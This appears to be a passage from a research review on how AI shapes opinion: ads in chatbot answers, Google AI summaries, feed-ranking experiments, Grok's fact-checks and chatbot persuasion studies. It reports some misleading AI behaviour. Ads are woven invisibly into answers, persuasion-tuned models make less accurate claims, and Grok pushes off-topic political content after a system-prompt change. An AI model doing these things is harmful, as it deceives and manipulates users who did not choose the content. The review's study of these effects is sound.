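The large AI companies appear to have kept advertisements separate from answers so far. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (May 2026) reported that the main documented systems, from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, put advertisements in clearly labelled units, visually separate from the AI's text. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) also gave OpenAI and Perplexity, an AI search company, as examples of companies that leave the answer unchanged and add a matching advertisement to it. This part of the industry changes quickly, and a company could drop the practice without much notice.

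Readers can skip a separate, labelled advertisement much as they skip one beside ordinary search results, so it needs a large attention discount. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) uses the term "generated native advertising" for advertisements that the model blends into its answer. Readers can't skip these in the same way, because they have to read the sentence to recognise it as an advertisement.

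The May paper also summarises experiments on this kind of advertising. People often failed to detect advertisements woven into chatbot responses, and could find those responses at least as helpful as ones without advertising. This evidence partly overlaps with the bookshop study, which the paper cites. People do seem to fear the practice. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports an April 2025 survey of 48 people about advertisements in AI answers. More than a third of the responses raised trust and objectivity, including worries about hidden advertising. The sample is too small to show how common the fear is among the public.

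Ai and colleagues tested where people prefer an advertisement to appear in an AI model's answer. They matched each of 258 conversations with an advertisement of about 25 words and placed the advertisement before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. They made each version with and without a "Sponsored" label. People then compared the versions two at a time and answered six questions about each pair, including which version read more smoothly, which advertisement was easier to notice and which version they preferred. This gave 18,576 judgements in all.

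People tended to dislike placements that made the advertisement more visible. When advertisements were labelled, people preferred them closer to the end of the answer. A company that wanted to please its users would therefore label its advertisements and put them last, where people who stop reading once they have their answer would not see them. Advertisers, however, push for text that people read without recognising it as advertising.

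The experiment measured which advertisements participants preferred, not whether the advertisements persuaded them. Participants had to compare the advertisements and judge how visible they were, so they couldn't ignore them. The question about clicking asked which advertisement they would choose if they had to click on one. To measure influence, researchers would have to give people answers with and without an advertisement in the text, let them read as little as they liked, and later record what they bought.

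### Advertisements that AI writes

Using a model to write an advertisement for an ordinary slot in a feed or before a video changes the wording but not how it is delivered, so viewers can ignore it as easily as one written by a copywriter. Salvi and colleagues list political advertisements, vaccination messages and news articles among the kinds of text in which language models have proved persuasive. But there seems to be little direct evidence on how AI-written political advertisements affect people who can scroll past them.

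In Srinivasan's experiment, the NRA advertisement moved support for gun control by about a quarter of a standard deviation among people who had to watch closely to be paid. As a rough estimate, if only 30 per cent of people shown it in a feed paid that much attention, and the rest were unaffected, the average effect would be about 0.075 standard deviations. If a model could write a version that was 20 per cent more persuasive, the average would rise to 0.09, whereas doubling the share who paid attention would raise it to 0.15. Attention therefore matters more than better writing, unless the better writing also makes people stop scrolling.

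AI could have a larger effect by making advertisements cheap to produce. A campaign that can afford hundreds of versions could aim a different one at each group of voters, including groups previously too small to justify paying a copywriter. Salvi and colleagues warn that the methods in their bookshop could be used for political microtargeting, which tailors messages to narrow groups. Their participants, however, were choosing among novels they mostly valued at less than a dollar, and a voter who already supports a party has a much stronger reason to resist persuasion.

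## A field experiment that hid AI summaries in real searches

Agarwal and Sen changed what people saw when they used Google for their own purposes on their own computers. Their tool was a browser extension, a small program that runs inside Chrome and can alter a page before the user sees it. In the experiments on mock pages and writing assistants, by contrast, participants knew they were reading or writing for a study.

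### Three versions of Google

The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific in January 2026 and followed each for two weeks. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. The extension checked their recent browsing history to exclude people who used their computers mostly for paid surveys. PPC Land reports that 3,710 people started the screening and 1,065 took part. The researchers removed 19 people who rated search results for Google as a job, because their searches were unlikely to be typical.

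Software then put each participant in one of three groups at random:

- For 396 people, the control group, Google worked as usual.
- For 374 people, the extension removed the AI summary whenever Google would have shown one, and moved the other results up to fill the gap.
- For 295 people, the extension sent every search to AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

The removal was hard to spot. Pages took about two seconds to load with or without it, and over 95 per cent of people in the first two groups later said they had noticed no change or weren't sure. They are therefore unlikely to have changed their behaviour to suit the researchers.

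### The effect on clicks

In the first two groups, about 41 per cent of searches triggered a summary. That is more than twice the rate in Pew's 2025 data, though the experiment covered only fairly active users on computers. On these searches, people clicked through to a website 0.62 times per search when the extension hid the summary and 0.37 times when it didn't.

Agarwal (2026), in *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*, puts the reduction at 39.8 per cent. Zero-click searches increased by 34.5 per cent, from 54 to 73 per cent of searches. These figures come from the paper's June revision. The April draft put the reduction at 38 per cent and the increase at 33 per cent.

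Searches that triggered no summary provide a check on the causal claim. The extension had nothing to remove from those pages, so the two groups should have clicked about equally often, and they did. The April draft reports 0.63 clicks per search in the control group and 0.66 in the group with summaries hidden, a difference that chance could explain. If the second group had happened to include people who click more, or if the extension had affected browsing in some other way, the gap seen on searches with summaries should have appeared here too.

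The researchers also swapped the two groups after the first two weeks, when about 60 per cent of participants still had the extension. Sen told Seufert in the podcast interview *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks* that hiding the summaries increased clicks again.

Most searches return no summary, so the effect across all searches is smaller. The April draft reports 0.52 clicks per search when summaries were shown and 0.64 when they were hidden, a fall of just under a fifth.

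### Reading the summary or losing sight of the links

More than 87 per cent of the summaries appeared at the top of the page. Hiding those increased clicks by 88 per cent, while hiding summaries further down had no measurable effect. Google decides where a summary goes, so the two groups of searches could differ in other ways. But when the extension hid the summaries, people clicked at fairly similar rates in both groups (0.60 and 0.69 times per search), which suggests that position itself matters.

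A summary at the top also pushes the links down the page, which might reduce clicks even if the summary contained nothing useful. The experiment didn't test this, since no group saw a box of the same size with nothing useful in it. The results by type of search suggest that clicks fell mostly because people read the answer. Summaries reduced clicks by 0.26 per search when people wanted information, and had no clear effect when they wanted a particular website or something to buy. But the last two types of search were much less common, so their estimates are noisy.

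These figures help narrow down the reading rate, which earlier estimates put anywhere from 10 to 39 per cent. The summary replaced a website visit in about 19 of every 100 searches that triggered a summary, compared with at most about 6 in Pew's logs. If people skipped the links because the summary had told them enough, they read at least part of it in those 19 searches. Others will have read it and clicked anyway, so the reading rate would be at least about 19 per cent. That is above the 11 per cent at which the unchosen channel overtakes the chosen one in the invented advertisement example. The true rate could be lower if many people gave up on links they could no longer see.

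Summaries also reduced clicks among people who seem unlikely to open a chatbot. In the April draft, participants who rated their comfort with AI tools below 4 out of 5 made 0.15 fewer clicks per search when a summary appeared, compared with 0.28 fewer among more comfortable participants. The effect was larger among people over 37 than among younger people, although chatbot users tend to be young. It did not differ by trust in AI to a statistically significant degree.

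### Advertisements, search frequency and satisfaction

Summaries had no detectable effect on clicks on sponsored results, but people clicked these only about twice in 100 searches, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest change.

The result for search frequency is also imprecise. People in the control group made an average of 98 searches, and those without summaries made about five fewer. The 95 per cent range, calculated from the standard error, runs from 22 fewer to 12 more, so summaries may lead people to search noticeably more or somewhat less.

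The satisfaction results are more precise. On five-point scales, both groups rated Google at about 4 for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, argues that this dismantles Google's main defence of the summaries, but the claim in her article's headline that they "Give Users Nothing" goes too far. Agarwal told Seufert that a summary might make a search slightly more convenient in a way people have forgotten two weeks later. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of whether people were well informed, because they may be satisfied with a wrong answer, or with a slow search that gets them a better one.

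### People who refused AI Mode

Participants in the AI Mode group dropped out much faster than the others. Some gave up a bonus payment by uninstalling the extension early to get their usual search page back. Others installed a second extension that forced Google to show plain web results, and the researchers counted them as dropping out at their first such search.

Search Engine Journal's *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks* describes a similar experiment in which researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Northeastern University tracked 1,100 people for a week. Participants whose searches went to AI Mode were more likely to try Bing, DuckDuckGo or Yahoo.

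This is good evidence that people will avoid AI imposed on them, at least when it replaces a page they are used to. It is weaker evidence that they were avoiding AI itself, because neither experiment sent a group to an unfamiliar search page without AI, and people might have rejected that too.

Ordinary summaries didn't drive people away in the same way. The control group, which kept them, dropped out at about the same rate as the group that didn't see them. The selective-exposure discount for people who leave the product therefore seems small for AI summaries, at least over two weeks. However, people who strongly dislike summaries may already have left Google and so could not have joined the experiment.

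Dropout also makes the AI Mode results harder to interpret, because the people who stayed had partly selected themselves. They made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.53 in the control group. If they liked AI answers more than average, they might have clicked less than the control group even on an ordinary results page, and AI Mode's effect on clicks would be smaller than this gap. Their satisfaction was 1.14 points lower than the control group's, and the actual effect was probably larger, because the people who hated AI Mode most had left. Agarwal and Sen therefore treat these results as exploratory.

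### Visits to Wikipedia before and after the launch

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, relied on the timing of Google's AI Overviews launch rather than controlling what anyone saw. Google launched the feature in the United States in May 2024 and in other countries later. For each of about 500,000 Wikipedia articles, they compared monthly visits from search engines to the English and German versions before and after the U.S. launch. They made the same comparison between English and French.

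The German version shows what might have happened to the English version without AI summaries. For example, if English visits fell to 90 per cent of their earlier level and German visits to 95 per cent, the estimated effect would be a fall of about 5 per cent (0.90 ÷ 0.95 = 0.947). The paper's October version estimates a fall of 5.45 per cent relative to German and 4.82 per cent relative to French, or about 100 million visits a month.

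These figures are compatible with Agarwal and Sen's much larger one. Many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the United States, and Google showed summaries for only some searches. Suppose 40 per cent of the visits came from American searches and 30 per cent of those searches returned a summary. If summaries reduced clicks by 40 per cent, total visits would fall by 4.8 per cent (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.4). The first two numbers are invented, so the example shows only that both studies could be right.

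The Wikipedia estimate is less secure because it depends on the comparison language. Against Japanese, the fall is 16.5 per cent. An April version of the paper, which counted all page views and used Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, put it at about 15 per cent. The method also assumes that English and German visits would otherwise have followed parallel trends. If English speakers took up chatbots faster than German speakers in those months, the data would look much the same. The results leave little room for such differences. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan calculate that the German result holds if departures from parallel trends after the launch were up to 40 per cent as large as the biggest one before it, and that the limit for French is 35 per cent.

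### Google's objections

Google rejects most outside research on lost clicks. It told reporters that Pew's study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. The fullest reply came from Reid (2025), who runs Google Search, in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*. She wrote that total clicks to websites were "relatively stable" from year to year and that their average quality had risen. She criticised outside reports for relying on isolated examples or on falls in traffic that began before the AI features launched.

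Some of this criticism is fair. A website can lose visitors for many reasons, and comparing searches with and without summaries doesn't separate the effect of the summary from the effect of the question. But these objections don't apply to an experiment that removes summaries at random, and Reid wrote her criticism five months before this experiment began.

Total clicks can also stay stable while clicks per search fall, if people search more, as Reid says they do. The experiment found no sign of this increase, but its estimate for search frequency has a wide range, and two weeks is too short to show whether people gradually start asking Google more questions.

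The claim about quality is easier to test. Reid defines a quality click as one where the user doesn't quickly go back, and she later argued that summaries mostly remove "bounce clicks", where the user does. Summaries eliminated about 40 per cent of the clicks made without them. If most of these had been bounces, clicks in the group without summaries should have looked worse on average, but the groups were similar in how often people pressed the back button, how often they left within ten seconds and how long they stayed.

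Google may be measuring something else, such as purchases, which the extension couldn't track. But according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands AI Search Links Without New Click Data*, a Google representative told a journalist who asked for figures in May 2025 that there was "no data to share", and the company made its later claims without data too. Google could run the same experiment on millions of people, and Agarwal thinks it must already have done so.

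### From clicks to opinions

The experiment measured what people did, so it can't show whether summaries changed what they believed. The registered plan for *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) listed clicks, scrolling, time spent and the experience of searching as outcomes. The closest measure of belief was a question about trust in AI-generated information, and two weeks without summaries made no difference to people's answers.

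Counting lost clicks doesn't show how summaries affect opinion, because that depends on what readers would have learned from the websites they didn't visit. Readers also rarely see the pages behind a summary. Agarwal and Sen found that only about 8 per cent of clicks came from links inside the summaries.

It is unclear whether anyone has used an extension to test whether summaries affect opinions. The Pennsylvania and Northeastern experiment reported results on clicks, satisfaction and switching between search engines, but its method would need only a few changes to measure opinions. Researchers could ask participants about a dozen public questions, including a coming ballot measure, then hide summaries for a random half of them and ask everyone again a few weeks later. The extension would also have to save the text of every summary, including the hidden ones, so that independent raters could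 score which side it favoured. If summaries persuade people, those who saw them should move further towards the favoured side than those who made similar searches with the summaries hidden.

The main obstacle is the number of people required. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect, a common rule of thumb is:

participants per group = 16 ÷ d²

At a 39 per cent reading rate, the benefit summaries in the raw-milk experiment would have had a d of about 0.13, which requires about 950 people per group to detect. If only one participant in ten looks up the ballot measure, the average effect across everyone falls to 0.013, and the experiment needs about 95,000 people per group. The search logs identify the people in both groups whose searches would have triggered a summary, so researchers can compare only those people and recruit about 9,500 per group. Each group would still be about nine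 times the size of Agarwal and Sen's whole sample. Real summaries are also probably less one-sided than the raw-milk ones, so their effect would be harder to detect.

Asking participants to look up the measure in their own words would reduce the number further. They would still not have asked for a summary, but some of them would never have searched for the subject on their own, and they might read more carefully than usual.

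The extension can also stop working when Google changes the code of its results page. In the Pennsylvania and Northeastern experiment, it hid 90 per cent of summaries on the first day and none by the end for this reason. Overall it hid about half, which would roughly halve any measured effect on opinion and quadruple the number of participants needed to detect it. A similar problem is that a Chrome extension on a computer can't hide the summaries people see on their phones.

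## Field experiments on recommendation feeds

Agarwal and Sen hid summaries from people's ordinary searches but didn't measure their political opinions. Researchers who ran similar experiments on social media feeds did measure them, so those experiments offer the best field evidence on whether unchosen exposure changes what people think. The AI in these experiments mostly selects posts that people wrote.

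A feed usually chooses its posts in a few steps. Software collects candidates, both from accounts the user follows and from accounts she doesn't. A model then predicts from her past behaviour how likely she is to like each post, reply to it or repost it. Each reaction has a weight, which the platform sets, and the software adds up a score:

score = sum over reactions of (weight × predicted probability)

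The feed shows the posts with the highest scores first. In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A recipe that the user has a 10 per cent chance of liking and a 1 per cent chance of replying to scores 0.2. An insulting post about a senator that the user has a 4 per cent chance of liking and a 3 per cent chance of replying to scores 0.34, so it appears above the recipe. This can happen even if nobody at the platform favours insults, and the model doesn't change the text of either post.

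A chronological feed shows the newest posts first, without using predictions to rank them. Researchers can therefore test predictive ranking by giving some users a chronological feed instead.

### Facebook and Instagram without the ranking

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) showed randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first, with Meta's cooperation, for three months around the 2020 American election. The researchers recruited participants through invitations at the top of their feeds and asked them to complete five surveys, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. They expected the chronological feed to reduce political knowledge and participation.

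The change increased political content on Facebook by 15 per cent and content from untrustworthy sources by 69 per cent. Untrustworthy sources started from a low base, making up only 2.6 per cent of the average Facebook feed, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a release from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics. People also spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram.

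Participants' politics hardly changed. The effect on affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other) was not distinguishable from zero, and the 95 per cent range extended only about 0.03 standard deviations either side of the estimate. Participants also reported about as much political activity as the control group.

Two related experiments on Facebook had similar results. One removed reshared posts, which cut political news by more than half. CSMaP reports that participants then knew less about the news but were no less polarized. The other, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. None of the eight attitude measures changed detectably.

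These experiments show that changing one person's feed for a few months does little. They don't establish the broader claim in Axios's headline, "New research suggests Facebook algorithm doesn't drive polarization", because the person's friends and the people writing the posts still had ranked feeds. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that ranking may also influence what people write, because it rewards some posts with a larger audience. If ranking has made everyone's posts angrier, both the treatment and control groups would see those posts, and the comparison would miss the effect.

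### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching people to a chronological feed changes many things at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only how many hostile political posts people saw on X. The figures here come from that text, and *Science* published a later version in 2025.

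The researchers built a browser extension that sent each participant's feed to a language model. The model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for the treatment group. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics. Both experiments ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with feeds left unchanged for the first three days.

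Participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100 degrees. People who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95 per cent range 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). If ratings had a standard deviation of about 20 degrees, each effect would be a Cohen's d of about 0.1.

Both ranges come close to zero, so either result alone is fairly weak evidence. But the two effects went in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, and short surveys inside the feed showed the same pattern. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their use of X, so few probably adjusted their answers to suit the researchers.

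The second experiment made only a small change to what participants saw. Before the change, they saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile. The extension raised exposure to hostile posts by 23 per cent, or roughly four a day.

Piccardi and colleagues compare the effects to about three years of the long-run rise in American polarization. This comparison helps in judging the size of the shift but does not measure how long it lasts. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, and by then the changes in anger and sadness that people had reported while scrolling were no longer detectable.

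### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's own ranking without the company's cooperation. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 active American users to stay on one of X's two feeds, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. "For you" is algorithmic and adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, while "Following" is chronological. About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

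| Outcome | Effect of turning the algorithm on | Effect of turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Prioritized issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

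The differences are in percentage points, and all those in the first column but none in the second are statistically significant. On an index combining the questions about policy and current events, turning the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95 per cent range 0.04 to 0.21). Turning it off moved them 0.02 in the same direction, if at all, and this estimate is precise enough to rule out an opposite shift of 0.12. Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarization.

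The algorithm modestly increased the share of conservative posts, from 14.6 per cent of the chronological feed to 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic one, while liberal posts rose from 32 to 33 per cent. It had a larger effect on which kinds of accounts appeared. Posts from news organizations fell from 26.7 to 11.3 per cent of the feed, and posts from political activists rose from 21.5 to 27.3 per cent.

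Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain why the two switches had different effects. The algorithm shows a user posts from conservative activists, and she follows some of them. If she later returns to the chronological feed, she still sees their posts. Among participants who started on the chronological feed, some spent the seven weeks of the experiment on the algorithmic feed. At the end, their chronological feeds would have contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who hadn't switched, though only a small group supplied these data.

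This could also explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram. Most users there had seen ranked feeds for years before Guess and colleagues turned the ranking off. If the ranking had affected their views partly through the accounts it led them to follow, three months without ranking would not have undone that part of the effect.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. People who started on the chronological feed had chosen it over X's default, so they may react differently to an algorithm from people who never changed the setting. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for age, education and other measured differences, but they accept that a trait such as a desire for control could still matter. Many of these users had probably tried the algorithmic feed before leaving it, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of first exposure. New follows are a more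 convincing explanation for why the effect persists than for how it began, because only about four more people in 100 followed any conservative account, fewer than changed their view of the Trump investigations.

A direct test would turn the algorithm on for a few weeks, then turn it off for a random half of the same people, and remove the newly followed accounts for some of them.

### Why the results differ

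The three sets of results conflict less than their headlines suggest. In both the Guess and colleagues study and the X experiment, switching between ranked and chronological feeds didn't detectably change how people felt about the other party. Piccardi and colleagues did change those feelings, but they removed about nine-tenths of the hostile posts that people would otherwise have seen. Neither feed switch targeted hostile posts.

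The studies do conflict on political opinions, which changed when users turned on X's algorithm but not in the Meta experiments. Sample size can't be the reason, because the Meta experiments could have detected effects much smaller than 0.12 standard deviations. Two possible reasons are the direction of the switch and the platform. About half of the posts in Gauthier and colleagues' data were political, compared with about 14 per cent on Facebook in 2020. Gauthier and colleagues also asked about current events, on which people may have had less settled opinions than they had about Joe Biden and Trump a few weeks before an election.

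The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), considers the X and Meta findings complementary. He thinks an algorithm built to hold attention will amplify whichever political content already engages users, so the effect could run in a different direction in another country. The X experiment also can't show what X's algorithm does now, because the company can change it at any time.

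### How much of a feed AI made

AI also writes some of the posts that feeds rank. There seems to be no good estimate of how common these posts are in the feeds people see. The available figures mostly count published posts, whether or not anybody saw them.

*Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a study of machine-written text on Reddit, cites one of the larger counts, in which a detector classified about 2.5 per cent of 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024 as AI-generated. The same research estimated the share at about 40 per cent for articles on Medium and Quora, where people publish longer texts.

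Detectors make two kinds of mistake. They miss some AI posts and they flag some human ones. If a researcher knows both error rates, she can correct the estimate:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The detection rate is the share of AI posts that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of human posts that it flags. The table applies the formula to both figures, using invented error rates.

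| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True share if 2.5% flagged | True share if 40% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 0.6% | 43% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 44% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 4.0% | 80% |

When AI posts are rare, most of the posts a detector flags can be false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 2 per cent would mean that Reddit had only about a quarter as many AI posts as the detector reported. For Medium and Quora, missed posts matter far more. Newer models and light human editing probably make AI text harder to detect, so a detector's accuracy on older posts is a poor guide to its accuracy on recent ones.

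For *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), researchers checked by hand for AI-generated content in the top 30 search results for each of 13 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. People can still miss convincing AI-generated images. The results also came from searches for chosen subjects, so even a perfect count would not show how much of a feed is AI-generated.

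The platforms' own labels aren't comparable either. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) quotes TikTok's definition, which covers any image, video or audio that machine learning has generated or modified. The art site Pixiv counts only work made entirely or mostly by AI, so a photograph with an AI filter would count as AI-generated on TikTok but not on Pixiv.

Even an accurate estimate of the share of posts that come from AI wouldn't give their share of views, because ranking determines how many people see each post. If 3 per cent of posts came from AI but each got five times as many views as a human post, they would supply about 13 per cent of views. Researchers could measure exposure by recording the feeds of a random sample of users, as Gauthier and colleagues did for political content, and testing their detector on posts of known origin from the same months.

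### Grok's public replies on X

On X, anyone can tag xAI's chatbot, Grok, in a reply to a post, and Grok then answers in public. The person who tagged it has chosen to receive AI output, but other people reading the thread haven't.

Many of the questions are requests to check a claim. According to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to the chatbot in its first six months on the platform. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026. Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 posts in their main sample and called 51.4 per cent of those posts true.

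Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, analysed 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025 and found that the median reply had only 44 views and no likes. They conclude that the person who asked is the main audience. Their own figures seem to contradict this, because one person is unlikely to account for most of 44 views. A typical reply probably appears in front of more people who didn't ask for it than people who did, although a view doesn't mean that anyone read it.

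The median is also a poor guide to total exposure. If 99 replies got 44 views each and one got 100,000, that one reply would account for 96 per cent of all views. To estimate how much unchosen exposure Grok creates, researchers would need the average number of views as well as the median.

X also shows Community Notes, short corrections that volunteers write and rate. A note appears directly under a post once enough contributors with different rating histories find it helpful. Readers see it without asking for it, and it is much harder to miss than a reply in a thread. Only 3.3 per cent of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample had a visible note. Language models have started writing notes too, and *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) evaluates some of them on X itself.

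Grok's answers can change what people believe. In a survey experiment reported in *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand showed AI fact-checks to some of 1,592 Americans. The fact-checks made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their response depended partly on which political party they supported. Exposure was forced, so the effect on someone scrolling through a thread should be smaller.

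Grok's answers are not always right. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5 per cent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64 per cent of the time. In a larger sample of 188 posts, which Wack and Warren cite from the same research, the figures were 57.9 and 59.3 per cent. Grok may therefore agree with fact-checkers nearly as often as they agree with each other, but fact-checkers often disagree. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes problems during a fast-moving conflict, when reliable sources are scarce and fabricated videos are common.

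On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering questions about unrelated subjects, such as baseball, with comments on claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, so even people who had asked it something got political content they hadn't asked for. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each question.

The episode shows how one change can push thousands of answers in the same direction, so that their errors don't cancel out. People noticed this change quickly because the replies were off-topic. An instruction to slightly favor one side when someone asked about South Africa would have been much harder to spot. It is unclear whether the replies changed anyone's opinion. If they had about as many views as Grok's other replies that spring, most reached few people directly, and news coverage and screenshots probably reached many more.

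### How past behaviour selects for the user

A feed selects posts for users based on their earlier choices. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, conservative posts made up 9.3 per cent of the political content in Democrats' algorithmic feeds, compared with 54.2 per cent for Republicans and independents. The model therefore does most of the selecting that cable viewers did themselves with a remote control.

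However, the algorithm showed Democrats considerably more of the conservative content they had avoided. In the chronological feed, which contains only accounts they follow, the share of such content was 5.4 per cent. Arceneaux and Johnson's argument suggests that such people should be easy to persuade once a message reaches them, but Democrats' views barely changed. Republicans and independents, whose share of conservative content changed less, seem to have accounted for most of the effect, though the sample was too small to test the difference reliably. If the difference is real, reaching people who avoid a message is not enough to persuade them, at least when it comes from people they can recognize as political opponents.

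People whom the experiment moved from X's chronological feed to its algorithmic one were more likely to keep up their use of X than people who stayed on the chronological feed. The experiment paid them to remain on their assigned feed, but not to scroll for longer. By contrast, people dropped out of the search experiment to avoid AI Mode. Few people seem likely to leave a platform to avoid its ranked feed, so the selective-exposure discount for leaving should be small.

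The results from Piccardi and colleagues don't apply to people who never see political posts, such as a user who follows only football clubs and cooks. They admitted only people whose feeds were at least 5 per cent political, and about a third of the posts their participants saw were about politics or social issues.

The effects measured in these experiments already account for inattention, because participants could scroll past anything. Estimating the average effect across the whole population also requires a figure for reach. About 21 per cent of American adults say they use X, according to a Pew figure quoted by Science Media Centre Spain. If 76 per cent of them use the algorithmic feed, as in the X experiment, and it moves each of them by 0.12 standard deviations, the average effect across all adults would be about 0.02 standard deviations (0.21 × 0.76 × 0.12). The effect is probably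 smaller for occasional users than for the active users in the experiment. People also use X for years, and the experiment's seven weeks are too short to show whether the effect grows, fades or stays the same.

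## How the evidence compares with experiments on chatbots

Switching people from X's chronological feed to its ranked feed for seven weeks moved their opinions by 0.12 standard deviations. In experiments with chatbots, a single conversation has moved opinions by about half a standard deviation, but the researchers told the chatbot which side to argue and paid people to talk to it.

### What a persuasive conversation does

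*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models and rated it again. They could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. In the average condition, opinion moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

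Models were most persuasive when researchers told them to supply facts and evidence (10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive). Giving the model details about the participant added less than a point. The instruction to use facts also made some models less accurate. Under that instruction, 62 per cent of claims from one version of GPT-4o passed an automated fact-check, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

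Some participants read a 200-word message from the model instead of talking to it, which is much closer to reading a search summary. A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved people 3.6 points, or 52 per cent, further than its written message did. This implies that the message alone moved them about 7 points, two-thirds as far as the conversation. The benefit summaries in the raw-milk experiment had a similar effect, if their six-point scale is converted to a 100-point one.

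*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with elite debaters and professional canvassers in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. Conversations on political issues lasted a median of 14 minutes. In these, AI moved opinion by 13.9 points relative to people who had chatted about something non-political, compared with 8.3 points for the debaters and 6.9 for the canvassers.

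The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37.

Voters may be harder to move on candidates than on policies. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

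People's opinions also don't reliably predict what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments on eight issues, each tied to a real British petition. A later 2026 study cites this work as showing that a chatbot's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated. In the later study's own test, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. That is a large effect on behaviour, but giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller step than changing one's vote.

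### How quickly the effects fade

In the first of the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. The 2026 team surveyed 2,782 people again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent range 0.4 to 3.3), or about 14 per cent of the original effect. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, a remainder that chance could explain. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

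The 1.9 points that remained are some evidence that the original shift was real. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people who were only saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear would be unlikely to still show the shift months later.

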